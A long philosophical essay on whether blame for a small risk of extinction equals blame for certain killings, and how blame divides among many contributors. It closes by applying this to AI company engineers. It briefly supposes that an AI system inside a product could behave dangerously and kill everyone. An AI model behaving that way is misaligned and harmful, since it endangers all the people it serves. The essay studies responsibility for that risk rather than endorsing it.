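Enoch and Marmor accept that Brian has killed someone and Arnold hasn't, and that Brian's drive was the worse event, as one earthquake can be worse than another. But people are not morally responsible for everything their actions turn out to be. If the pedestrian was about to invent a cure for AIDS, Brian also prevented the cure, but we would hardly hold him responsible for millions of further deaths. Enoch and Marmor hold that responsibility depends on what a driver could have foreseen. Cynthia, who drives as carefully as possible and kills a pedestrian who crosses unexpectedly, is not to blame. Arnold and Brian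 both knew that drunk drivers kill people, so they are equally to blame.

It may still be right to punish Brian more, or for him to feel worse. Enoch and Marmor distinguish blameworthiness from reactions such as punishment, anger and remorse, which can also depend on other things. A court may want to deter people, for example. It also has to rely on evidence, and a crash is some evidence that the driver was especially reckless. These considerations explain much of our harsher treatment of Brian without implying that he is more blameworthy. Enoch and Marmor assume, rather than prove, that the Control Principle is plausible enough to keep unless somebody gives a very strong reason to drop it.

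Zimmerman separates how many things a person is responsible for from how blameworthy she is. If everyone dies in Single gamble, the agent is responsible for far more things than if everyone lives, but on his view she is no more blameworthy. This distinction makes the equivalence claim, which assigns her the same blame either way, seem less strange.

Zimmerman applies the same reasoning to luck in people's circumstances. George shoots Henry for insulting him. Georg would have shot Henrik for the same reason, but he is deaf and never heard the insults. Zimmerman thinks Georg is just as blameworthy as George. If he is right, people who don't have the machine but would use it to take a one-in-a-million gamble with humanity are as blameworthy as the agent who has it and uses it.

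Hartman, in *Accepting Moral Luck*, replies with the case of Charles, who has never gambled recklessly but would gamble away his family's savings in a casino if he lost his job. Suppose an angel tells his wife, Jan, about this. If she blamed Charles, he would be bewildered, because he hasn't done or decided anything she could protest against. According to Hartman, the most popular response to moral luck is to accept that luck in circumstances and character can affect blame but deny that luck in results can. The equivalence claim requires only the denial that luck in results can affect blame.

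The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two further arguments against outcome luck. Enoch compares moral choices to a basketball coach's choice of who takes the last shot of a tied game. We can judge how rational her choice was, given the odds, without knowing whether the ball went in, and Enoch thinks we can judge moral choices the same way. Matt Talbert considers two assassins who shoot the same victim. Theories of causation disagree about whether each assassin contributes more to the death when either shot would have been enough or when both were necessary. Talbert points out that switching theories would not change how blameworthy we think the assassins are. If the size of their causal contribution makes no difference to blame, it is hard to see why the death itself should.

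Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan based a theory of criminal law on similar ideas in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), written with Stephen Morse. On their theory, culpability lies in choosing to impose a risk on other people. It depends on how large the agent believes the risk is and why she imposes it, not on whether the harm happens. If somebody had secretly disconnected the gambler's machine, she would be just as culpable for switching it on. The theory applies easily to the gambler because she knows the odds and her only reason is a modest gain.

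### Judging the result as well

Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, uses our reactions to argue for outcome luck. We resent people more when they succeed in causing harm, and we feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves. Moore thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. Hartman agrees with the conclusion but doesn't rely on these reactions, because opponents can cite their own intuition that luck is irrelevant.

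Moore and Hartman also argue that nobody can consistently reject luck in results while accepting luck in circumstances. Moore's reason is that "luck is luck", which Hartman thinks merely restates the claim. Hartman instead compares three would-be murderers. Sneezy sneezes and never pulls the trigger, Off-Target fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and Bulls-Eye hits her victim. Hartman argues that if luck in circumstances makes Sneezy less blameworthy than Off-Target, then luck in results probably makes Off-Target less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye, because the women in each pair are alike in similar ways.

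One can reply that Sneezy and Off-Target are equally blameworthy, because a sneeze seems no more relevant to blame than a bird. Luck in circumstances seems more important in Nagel's example of a man who collaborates with the Nazis but would have led a harmless life if his company had moved him to Argentina in 1929. But the collaborator and his harmless counterpart live very different lives, whereas Off-Target and Bulls-Eye do the same thing until the bullet leaves the gun. Lewis's *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* draws a similar line. Luck in who is tempted can affect what people become and how they act, while luck in whether a shot hits affects neither.

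On Otsuka's compromise view, a person is blameworthy only if she had enough control to have been entirely blameless, but once she has freely taken a risk, the harm she causes can make her more blameworthy. If a reckless driver kills one person's dog and narrowly misses another's, the first owner can reasonably resent him more than the second owner can. The agent in Single gamble could have declined to gamble, so on Otsuka's view she may be much more blameworthy if everyone dies than if everyone lives. An opponent can answer that the first owner's extra resentment is understandable but not justified.

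If results do affect blame, the equivalence claim faces a problem however the gamble turns out. The agent in Named victims has killed 8,000 people, while the gambler has killed either nobody or a million times as many. Their blame could be equal only on average. If blame depended entirely on the number of people actually killed, the gambler's expected blame before the result would equal the blame for 8,000 killings. But expected blame isn't actual blame, just as a raffle ticket with expected winnings of a dollar doesn't entitle its holder to a dollar.

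Moore's argument also assumes that people blame others for results as such, and psychologists have tested whether they do. Fiery Cushman reported in 2008 that people judge whether an act was wrong mainly by what the agent believed and wanted, but that their judgements of blame and punishment also depend on the harm caused. This seems to support Moore. But when Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery (2019) showed participants a pair of stories that differed only in the outcome, participants tended to find both agents equally blameworthy. When each participant saw only one story, those who read about a worse outcome blamed the agent more.

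Almost all of that difference was associated with judgements of negligence. People who read only the harmful version thought the agent had been more careless, and blamed him accordingly. They seem to have inferred carelessness from the harm, much as Enoch and Marmor treat a crash as evidence of recklessness. We can't learn from these findings what Arnold and Brian deserve, because most people could be wrong about it. But Moore argues from people's reactions, and his argument is much weaker if they are reacting to supposed carelessness rather than to the death. In Single gamble, the odds are stated, so we already know how careless the agent was.

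### The missing premise

If results make no difference to blame, the gambler is equally blameworthy whether everyone lives or everyone dies. But she may still be less blameworthy than someone who kills 8,000 people for certain. Arnold and Brian made the same choice at the same odds, and only the results differed. The gambler and the killer made different choices, because the gambler believed that her act would almost certainly kill nobody, while the killer knew that hers would kill 8,000 people. Ignoring results doesn't remove that difference, since it existed before either act had any result.

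A defender of the equivalence claim therefore needs a further premise, the proportionality premise: other things equal, blame rises in proportion to the probability of the deaths multiplied by their number. There are other rules under which blame doesn't depend on whether anyone dies. In the table below, *p* is the probability that *n* people die. Under every rule, killing *n* people for certain carries *n* units of blame, and the blame for taking a risk is the same whether or not they die.

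| Rule for blame | Blame in Named victims | Blame in Single gamble |
|---|---|---|
| *p* × *n* | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| *p*² × *n* | 8,000 | 0.008 |
| √*p* × *n* | 8,000 | 8 million |

So people who reject outcome luck can consistently think that the gambler is much less blameworthy than someone who kills one person, or that she is a thousand times worse than someone who kills 8,000. On Alexander and Ferzan's theory, we judge blame by the risk and the agent's reasons, but this doesn't by itself favour any row of the table.

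The equivalence claim requires slightly less than proportionality. The four agents would be equally blameworthy as long as blame depended only on expected deaths, even if it levelled off as the numbers rose, so that killing a hundred people was only ten times as blameworthy as killing one. But a 1 per cent chance of killing a hundred people has one expected death, so it would be as blameworthy as killing one person, which is a tenth as blameworthy as killing the hundred for certain. A defender who lets blame level off must therefore also accept that cutting the odds by 99 per cent removes only 90 per cent of the blame.

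### Lewis's lottery

Criminal law seems to side with Moore, since courts in the United States punish murder more severely than attempted murder. Lewis wondered how this could be just. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy out of malice. Dee hits and Dum misses, so Dee gets the death penalty and Dum gets a short prison sentence. Yet they are equally wicked and put their victims in equal danger. Punishing Dee more doesn't deter people from succeeding, because nobody who attempts a murder separately chooses whether to succeed.

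Lewis's best explanation was that the practice is a lottery in disguise. He started with an open lottery, in which the court sentences everyone who attempts murder to the same risk of death that they imposed on their victim. A man who gave his victim an 80 per cent chance of dying draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and dies if he draws a short one.

Lewis then changed one detail at a time. An official could draw the straws before the trial and either keep the result secret or announce it straight away. The winners could get a short prison sentence, so that everyone takes the trial seriously. The official could replace the straws with an exact re-enactment of the crime, using a stand-in for the victim, and the criminal would die if the stand-in did. Finally, the crime could serve as its own re-enactment, so that the criminal dies if the victim died and otherwise goes to prison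 for a short time. Lewis thought that none of these changes made the system any less just, and the last version is how the law treats Dee and Dum. Dee is no guiltier than Dum, but he gets the harsher punishment because he in effect drew the short straw.

Lewis suspected that any such lottery is unjust, though he couldn't explain why. Enoch goes further in *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice*, concluding that if there is no moral luck, there should be no legal luck either. The Model Penal Code, a model statute for American states, partly removes legal luck by prescribing the same punishment for some attempts as for the completed crimes.

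The lottery suggests an argument for proportionality, although Lewis didn't make it. Perhaps blaming people by results is also a lottery, in which each death adds one unit of blame. Everyone who takes the same risk holds the same ticket and deserves the blame that ticket is worth. The natural way to value a ticket is to multiply the blame by the chance of incurring it, which makes the gambler's ticket worth 8,000 units.

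This argument assumes that a ticket's worth is its average, so it gives a critic who doubts proportionality no new reason to accept it. It also departs from Lewis's lottery, in which the court matches the probability of death but not the number of deaths, because a criminal has only one life to lose. The agent in Named victims would be certain to die, while the gambler would have a one-in-a-million chance of dying, a sentence a million times lighter. The gambler has already faced that risk, since she is one of the 8 billion people the gamble would kill. If sharing the risk were punishment enough, she would deserve no further punishment. To make the two sentences equal on average, the court would need a penalty for killing everyone that was a million times as severe as the penalty for killing 8,000 people, and no such penalty exists.

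### Does blame follow the odds?

Blame does not seem proportional to the chance of death when someone intends to kill. Lewis points out that one of two equally wicked people may be more dangerous because he has more skill or better equipment. Suppose a good marksman has an 80 per cent chance of killing his enemy and a poor one has 40 per cent. If both want the death equally and make the same effort, it is hard to believe that the poor marksman is only half as blameworthy.

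The odds matter more for the four agents in our cases because they don't want anyone to die. The poor marksman would welcome a higher chance of killing, whereas someone who risks killing people as a side effect may be willing to act partly because the chance is low. This fits Lazar's view that riskier killings wrong their victims more, but it does not show that halving the risk halves the blame.

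Drunk driving is a better test, because the driver doesn't want to hurt anyone. Suppose a drunken drive home has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing somebody, and a person who knowingly kills a stranger for an equally small gain deserves twenty years in prison. If punishment should be strictly proportional to the chance of death, the drunk driver deserves an hour and three-quarters. Most people would think that too lenient, even if they set aside the need to deter other drivers. The fault in being willing to endanger strangers for convenience doesn't seem to shrink in proportion to the risk. If so, the proportionality premise understates the blame for small risks, and the gambler might be even worse than someone who kills 8,000 people.

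A defender of proportionality can answer that we are bad at imagining small fractions of a killing, and that the drunk driver's offence seems worse only because we picture an accident. We also tend to assume that a drunk driver drives drunk regularly. These are reasonable doubts, but they apply equally to any intuition that supports proportionality.

*Beyond killing one to save five* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies of how people trade off probabilities against deaths. In the third, a missile is about to hit a house with several people inside. Bob can destroy the missile with a rocket, but the explosion may kill people standing in a field. Some participants read that the rocket would certainly kill one person, and others that it had a 50 per cent chance of killing two or a 1 per cent chance of killing a hundred. All three versions had one expected death. Other versions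 had up to four, including a 1 per cent chance of killing 400 people. The researchers recruited 706 people and kept the 616 who passed an attention check. Each person read one version and rated whether Bob should fire, from −5 (very confident that he should not) to 5 (very confident that he should).

The average rating fell from 2.97 when Bob could save five people for each expected death to 1.41 when he could save only 1.25. But if the expected numbers stayed the same, the probability made no significant difference. The average rating was 2.18 when the chance of killing people was 1 per cent and 2.00 when it was 100 per cent, with no clear trend in between. This is good evidence that people treat a larger number of potential deaths as making up for a lower probability, at least when they judge such cases one at a time. If they had ignored the odds, we would expect them to have objected much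 more to risking 400 lives than to taking four.

But they don't always multiply. In the fourth study, with 603 participants, the harm was certain and the benefit was uncertain. The expected number saved was the same in both cases, but the average rating was 2.62 when the people in the house were otherwise sure to die and −0.41 when a much larger group had only a 1 per cent chance of being hit.

The missile study is only indirect evidence about the gambler. Participants judged what Bob should do, not how much blame he would deserve for doing it, and Cushman's results suggest that people can answer those questions differently. Bob was also trying to save lives, while the gambler wants only a modest gain. The lowest probability in the study, 1 per cent, is ten thousand times as high as one in a million. People who treat a 1 per cent chance of killing a hundred like one certain death might not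 treat a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million the same way.

The trade-off was less exact in further experiments that included direct comparisons. In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues describe a study in which Bob could save two people with either of two rockets. One would certainly kill one bystander, and the other had a 25 per cent chance of killing four. The two rockets received nearly identical ratings when each participant read about only one, but participants who had to choose between them preferred the gamble. The researchers see no contradiction, because someone can think Bob should fire either rocket if it is the only one available and still prefer one when he has both.

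Comparing cases directly had opposite effects on judgements about results and judgements about odds. Kneer and Machery's participants tended to stop blaming one agent more than the other when they saw both outcomes, whereas Nelkin and colleagues' participants began to prefer one rocket once they saw both. If people judge better with both cases in front of them, these findings count against both outcome luck and the view that equal expected deaths make two acts equally bad. One can consistently reject both, but Nelkin and colleagues asked about what to do, so their comparison would need repeating with a question about blame.

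Nelkin and colleagues also found that people particularly object to making a death certain. Participants were confident that an agent should raise four bystanders' risk of death from 0 to 25 per cent to save two people, but also that he should not raise it from 75 to 100 per cent for the same purpose, although each change adds one expected death. In another study, people showed no significant preference between raising the risk from 0 to 95 per cent and raising it from 95 to 100 per cent. For four bystanders, the first increase adds 3.8 expected deaths and the second adds 0.2, so participants were willing to accept nineteen times as many expected deaths to avoid making them certain.

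If blame follows the same pattern, the agent in Named victims is more blameworthy than the gambler, because she leaves 8,000 people with no chance of survival, while the other three agents leave everyone a very good chance when they act. But it's hard to see why losing the last 5 per cent chance of survival should matter so much to a bystander who already has a 95 per cent chance of dying. Philosophers who want to rely on this result need a reason for it, and Nelkin and colleagues note that existing theories contain no such reason.

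Ryazanov and colleagues treat their participants' judgements about particular cases as evidence rather than proof. They weigh these judgements against general principles, which must be plausible in their own right. On this approach, the missile study gives the proportionality premise some support, but the direct comparisons and the aversion to certain death count against it. A philosopher with a strong independent argument for proportionality could still reasonably decide that the participants were mistaken.

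### When nobody is left to blame anyone

If Single gamble goes wrong, the gambler and everyone who could blame them will be dead. Hartman draws on Angela Smith's view that blame is a form of moral protest, and a protest requires somebody to make it. But the gambler could still be blameworthy. A man who murders the only other inhabitant of an island and then dies deserves blame, even though nobody is left to blame him.

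Judging by results creates a practical problem when the gamble is with extinction, because nobody would survive a bad result to judge it. Anyone able to pass judgement afterwards will find that everyone lived. On the view that deaths make an agent more blameworthy, the heaviest blame would be fitting only when nobody could express it, and every gambler who faced her critics would be blamed less because she was lucky. People also couldn't learn which gamblers were reckless from how often their gambles went wrong, as they can with drivers, because anyone looking back would see no extinctions, however reckless the gamblers were.

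Any blame for such a gamble therefore has to come before the result, based on the odds, what the agent knew and why she acted. People who reject outcome luck would judge her on that basis anyway. Those who accept it can treat the early judgement as provisional, but if everyone dies, no one will be left to make it harsher. Blaming her early also has a practical use, because she may still be able to switch off the machine.

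## How much of a shared risk can be blamed on one contributor?

The gambler works alone, so all 8,000 expected deaths count against her, and she can prevent them by switching off the machine. Most dangerous projects need many people, and one person leaving rarely stops one. We have to decide how many of a project's expected deaths to count against a contributor before we can apply the equivalence claim to her.

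Suppose 1,000 people work on a project that creates a 1 per cent chance that all 8 billion people die. They all know the odds, work for ordinary pay, and don't want a catastrophe. The project has 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 million expected deaths. The easiest way to calculate one person's share is to divide by 1,000, which gives 80,000 expected deaths.

Her marginal contribution, the difference her participation makes to the risk, may be far higher or lower than that. It depends on how much risk the other 999 would create without her.

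| What happens if one person leaves | Fall in the risk | Expected deaths she adds by staying | Sum for all 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work shrinks in proportion | one in 100,000 | 80,000 | 80 million |
| The others cover most of her work | one in a million | 8,000 | 8 million |
| The project fails | one in 100 | 80 million | 80 billion |

The expected deaths attributed to each contributor add up to the project's total of 80 million only if the work shrinks in proportion as people leave. If the others cover for whoever leaves, the individual figures add up to a tenth of that total. Asking about one person at a time then misses the other 72 million expected deaths. A thousand departures would together remove the whole 1 per cent risk, an average of one in 100,000 each, so if the first removes only one in a million, some later ones must remove more than the average. If everyone is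 indispensable, the individual figures add up to ten times the world's population, because the sum includes the same 80 million expected deaths a thousand times.

This arithmetic is sound. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins by two votes to one. Either judge who voted for him could have changed the result, and so could he, so three people each made the difference to a single victory.

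### Dividing the total into shares

Parfit called dividing a total into shares a mistake, and explained why with a story about a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save them all. In one version, four people are already available, and a fifth can either join them or save ten other people alone. If each rescuer is credited with an equal share of the total, joining counts as saving twenty people, so the fifth person should join, and the ten die needlessly. In another version, only three others are available, so the rescue fails unless a fourth person joins, but he could save fifty people elsewhere. His share of the hundred miners would be twenty-five, so by the same reasoning he should save the fifty, and fifty more people die than if he had joined.

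Parfit's remedy is to compare everything that happens if a rescuer joins with everything that happens if he doesn't. By this count, when all four rescuers are needed to save a hundred people, each saves all hundred with the others' help. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, agrees that dividing by the size of the group adds nothing morally significant.

The same mistake is possible with risks. Suppose one of the thousand pays for a vaccination programme out of her salary, and 20,000 people will die if she leaves and it closes. If her colleagues would cover most of her work, leaving prevents only 8,000 expected deaths, so 12,000 more people die on average. Equal shares would wrongly favour leaving, because they count 80,000 expected deaths prevented. If she is indispensable, leaving prevents 80 million expected deaths. Equal shares would still count only 80,000, so a programme that saved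 a million lives would wrongly seem a good reason to stay.

The equal share is still a sensible way to divide a bill. If the thousand people left one by one in random order, the risk would fall by an average of one in 100,000 when any particular person left, whichever row of the table was true. Game theorists call this average a Shapley value. If the thousand had to pay for insurance against the disaster they might cause, charging each of them a thousandth would be fair.

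Contributors' shares of blame don't have to add up to a fixed total. If two people push a man off a bridge together, each is a murderer. Similarly, if the project hired another 9,000 people without changing the risk, each person's equal share would fall from 80,000 expected deaths to 8,000, but the original staff would be no less blameworthy.

### Why the marginal figure doesn't measure blame either

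The marginal figure is the amount of risk a contributor would remove by leaving, so it helps her decide whether to leave. It is much less useful for deciding how much to blame her if she stays. In another of Parfit's cases, X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. The marginal figure for each is zero deaths, because he would have died from the other shot anyway, but both obviously acted wrongly.

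A marginal figure can even be negative. Suppose one of the thousand is careless, but the project would replace her with someone worse if she left. Her presence then lowers the risk slightly. If we assigned blame by the marginal figure, she would deserve credit, though she has done nothing to earn it except be less reckless than her replacement would have been.

Parfit's answer to the case of the two shooters, X and Y, is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does no harm by itself. He counts only the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is X and Y. Without that limit, the group could include Fred Astaire, who did nothing wrong, because Parfit, the victim in the example, would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently.

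This works for two shooters but not for a large workforce. Suppose any 900 of the thousand workers could create the full 1 per cent risk. The first hundred departures would change nothing, and the smallest group that could reduce the risk by leaving would be any 101 people. Each worker belongs to an enormous number of such groups. Parfit noticed the same problem in a case where five people stand on a platform that needs only four, and admitted that his principle needed a further claim.

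*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses a deeper objection by Eggleston, who thinks two of Parfit's positions conflict. If X's shot is wrong only because of what X and Y do together, then it seems that merely taking part can matter morally. But Parfit rejected equal shares because a rescuer who joins a group that doesn't need him does no good by joining. The article proposes a reading of Parfit that avoids the conflict. Other philosophers have accepted that taking part matters and built a theory of blame on it.

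### Joining in

In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the firestorm would have happened without any one of them. Kutz still holds each airman accountable for the firestorm, because each intended to do his part in a raid they carried out together. On his view, what a person does by joining a collective act includes more than the difference she makes to its result.

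On this view, each of the project's thousand contributors is answerable for a joint act with 80 million expected deaths, no matter how easily the project could have replaced them. The joint act is imposing the risk, so they are answerable for it even if the catastrophe never happens. The number of people who joined also doesn't matter, which avoids the difficulty about the payroll.

Someone can be answerable for an act with 80 million expected deaths without being as blameworthy as someone who kills 80 million people. Kutz thinks anyone who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable in some form, but the appropriate response depends on the person's role and on who is responding. He also thinks doing a wrong directly differs morally from being complicit in it. The blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* argues that nobody should accuse an individual Dresden airman of homicide,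 but that he has a lasting connection to the deaths which someone who stayed at home in Iowa does not. According to the post, he ought to feel regret, examine his conscience, and perhaps work for peace with Germany, and he would be morally defective if he shrugged off the deaths because he personally had no effect on the number killed.

Kutz's theory also fits a bombing raid better than it fits the project. The airmen meant to bomb the city, but the thousand only mean to build a product, and the risk is a side effect. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, widens the principle so that knowing participation in a collective harm is enough for blame. That covers the thousand, since they all know the odds. It might also cover a huge number of ordinary people, such as anyone who knowingly drives on a polluted road, so the wider principle needs a way to distinguish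 serious from trivial complicity.

### Degrees of complicity

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) separate the people who carry out a wrong together, whom they call co-principals, from people who contribute to a wrong that others carry out. In a later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they say each co-principal bears full responsibility for the outcome. Contributors can be more or less complicit. In a bank robbery, the getaway driver is a co-principal alongside the people holding the guns, while a clerk who sold them a map, guessing what it was for, is a contributor.

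It isn't obvious which of the thousand are co-principals. Lepora and Goodin compare a scientist who helps plan a nuclear bomb with one who does a technical job to someone else's specification, purely for pay. They count both as complicit in producing the bomb, but the planner's role is much larger. The few people who decided to go ahead with the project are probably co-principals in imposing the risk, and on this view each is responsible for all of it. Most of the others are contributors.

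*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book's framework, gives the blameworthiness of a contributor as

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness refers to the wrong itself. Responsibility depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily and knew, or should have known, what she was contributing to. If robbers force a bank teller to open the vault at gunpoint, his responsibility is zero, so his blame is zero. Someone who works only for the money has no shared purpose, but she still bears any blame from the first part of the formula.

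The contribution factor depends partly on what Lepora and Goodin call centrality, which is the proportion of the ways the wrong might come about, weighted by probability, in which the person's act is necessary. Suppose a project has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and one person's departure would reduce that chance by 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million. Her centrality is then one ten-thousandth. Multiplying that by the project's 80 million expected deaths gives 8,000, the same as her marginal contribution.

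So the framework doesn't replace marginal figures as completely as Kutz's does. Centrality is only one part of the contribution factor, which also depends on things like how early the act came, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the person helped make the plan. Since nobody has a scale for most of these, we can use the formula to help rank contributors, but not to work out how many killings a contribution is equivalent to.

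### "Somebody else would have done it"

The case of the two shooters suggests that a replaceable contributor can still be seriously blameworthy. A hired killer is not much less to blame if a rival would otherwise have taken the contract, and having many willing killers would not make any of them innocent.

The objection is that this blames a person regardless of what she changed. Suppose one of the thousand works on the project for a year, and then a colleague deletes everything she wrote without reading it. She had no effect on the risk. Lawson holds that people remain blameworthy even if they make no causal contribution, but blaming her for 80 million expected deaths seems a little like blaming a football supporter for the team's fouls.

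A replaceable person can still be a cause. If four members of a firing squad hit a prisoner's heart at the same moment, he would have died even if one of them had missed, but it would be odd for each marksman to claim that he had no part in the death. Lepora and Goodin call each shot "potentially essential", because the other three guns might have jammed. A contributor whose work went into the finished product is like a marksman whose bullet hit, even if someone else would otherwise have done the work. The comparison doesn't fit the programmer whose work was deleted, and it's easier to give up the claim that she is complicit in the result.

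A contributor whose colleague deleted her work may still be blameworthy for what she tried to do. If luck in results doesn't affect blame, then the deletion doesn't either, because she expected the project to use her work.

That reply doesn't help against a contributor who correctly believed all along that she was replaceable. If we judge her by her beliefs, we have to include her belief that leaving would reduce the risk by only one in a million. Lazar infers an agent's attitude from the risk she accepts. By that method, staying for her salary shows only that she values it at least as much as 8,000 lives, not whether she would stay if 80 million were at stake.

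Chappell's discussion of Parfit suggests asking whether one contributor's act depended on another's. In one example, Sam is about to kill an innocent man, and Jane can save somebody else's life only by killing the man first. Jane acts wrongly if she would have killed him even without Sam, but not if she does it only because he is about to die anyway. Sam acts wrongly in either case.

If a contributor would have kept her job even if the whole project depended on her, it's hard to see why the existence of a replacement should reduce her blame much. If she would have left, it should reduce her blame a good deal. Nearly everyone would claim that they would have left, though, and few would ever have to prove it. Jane had a better reason than a salary, since she was saving a life.

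Even a sincere contributor of this kind may have something else to answer for. If all thousand stay because the others would carry on without them, each may be right, and the risk is still 1 per cent. Chappell describes two surgeons who can save ten patients if they both catch the first train and two if they both catch the second, but none if they travel separately. If both catch the second train, neither could have done better alone, but together they could have saved eight more people. Parfit thought that someone in this position ought to consider whether she could have persuaded the group to do something better. One resignation removes 8,000 expected deaths, while a joint walkout removes 80 million. Someone who could have helped to organise a walkout and never tried can't defend herself just by pointing out how little she would have achieved by leaving alone.

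### What other people do next

The thousand contributors don't usually control what happens to their product. Suppose there is a one-in-two chance that their managers release it, a one-in-five chance that governments then fail to stop it, and a one-in-ten chance that it kills everyone once it is in use, either because of what users do with it or because an AI system inside it behaves dangerously. Multiplying these chances gives the 1 per cent.

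The chance of catastrophe rises with each decision that lets the product go ahead. Managers who release it create a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, or 160 million expected deaths. Officials who could block it then but choose not to accept a 10 per cent chance, or 800 million. They may well be more to blame than the people who built it. But this does not reduce the blame on the builders, who knew when they did the work that managers might release the product and governments might let them.

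Lepora and Goodin say that a contributor's responsibility is smaller when many chances and choices still lie between her act and the wrong, because the wrong is then less certain to happen. That is reasonable if we haven't yet allowed for the uncertainty. In the example, though, the 1 per cent already includes every chance that somebody would prevent the disaster. Reducing a builder's blame again because other people had choices would count those choices twice. Lepora and Goodin also point out that an irreversible act can lock in what follows, so someone who takes such a step early may be more responsible than her distance from the catastrophe suggests.

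According to an old idea familiar to lawyers, another person's free choice breaks the chain of responsibility. If it always did, only the last person in a chain would be to blame. Lepora and Goodin discuss a case in which Sam makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, since he kills the woman, but he acts under duress and Sam doesn't, so Sam is more to blame. Duress makes that case easier to judge than one in which managers freely decide to take a risk. But a person who hands a loaded gun to someone openly planning a murder is still to blame, even though the murderer was free to put it down.

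Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, apply this to companies whose civilian AI systems end up in wars. They argue that developers are partly responsible for any use they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they never intended it. To illustrate an unforeseeable harm, they imagine that an evil stranger has secretly built a machine that kills a random person if you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. You might cause a death by breathing, but nobody could blame you for it. But someone who throws a rock at a person's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land.

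Foreseeability alone doesn't determine how much responsibility a developer has. A hammer manufacturer can foresee that somebody will use one in an assault, but hardly anyone blames the manufacturer. Trusilo and Danks answer that military use of civilian AI is widely recognised and that developers can reduce their responsibility by taking steps to make it less likely. One could add that hammers do a lot of good and can't be used to kill 8 billion people. These are differences of degree, so it would be a mistake to expect a sharp line at which users' later choices stop being the maker's concern.

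Blame is particularly hard to pass on when an AI system takes the last step. If the system isn't a moral agent, it can't be blameworthy, and its behaviour is just another way the product can fail. Even if it is a moral agent, the people who built it knew that it might do something terrible.

After a catastrophe, it may be impossible to show that any one person made the difference, even if people survive to hold an inquiry. The same could be true of a smaller disaster with the same odds, even if the inquiry had perfect records. If the absence of any one of the thousand contributors would have cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9999 per cent, and could not have caused a disaster, there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the disaster would not have happened without a given contributor. The expected number of contributors whose absence would have prevented it is therefore 0.1, so there is at least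 a 90 per cent chance that no one person's absence would have prevented it.

Investigators in a real case would know even less. Parfit mentions a dose of radiation that causes a fatal cancer many years later, when nobody can trace it, but the harm is no less serious. Lepora and Goodin avoid this problem by judging contributors on what they could have expected when they acted. People who think actual deaths add to blame can't avoid it so easily. They would have to blame the thousand as a group for the deaths, or blame each member for deaths that would almost certainly have happened without her.

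## What follows for judging an AI engineer?

The thousand contributors knew their project's odds because the example stipulated them. Engineers at real AI companies can only guess, and several made their guesses public in September 2026.

### What people in the industry have said

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his accusation that the companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff had grasped them but were racing anyway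 because they expected no rival to be as responsible.

He claimed that both companies' safety work is inadequate to the pressure they are under, but not that it is fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that a company in a race would have to cut corners. He left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, and he still holds equity in OpenAI.

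Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger leads its work on alignment science, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans as ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Nolan reports that Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

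A 10 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 800 million expected deaths. That is the total for AI as a whole. Hubinger's contribution can't be calculated from it, and would be negative if his research makes AI safer. The 10 per cent is also very uncertain. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates of catastrophe as high as 99.99 per cent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has said 10 to 20 per cent, and calls all such numbers wild guesses.

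Ten months before Coxon left Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining it in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself could play an important part in human extinction. He took the job to help decide what character and values Claude should have. He believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He also thinks a person's own work can do enough good to justify a job at a company that does more harm than good.

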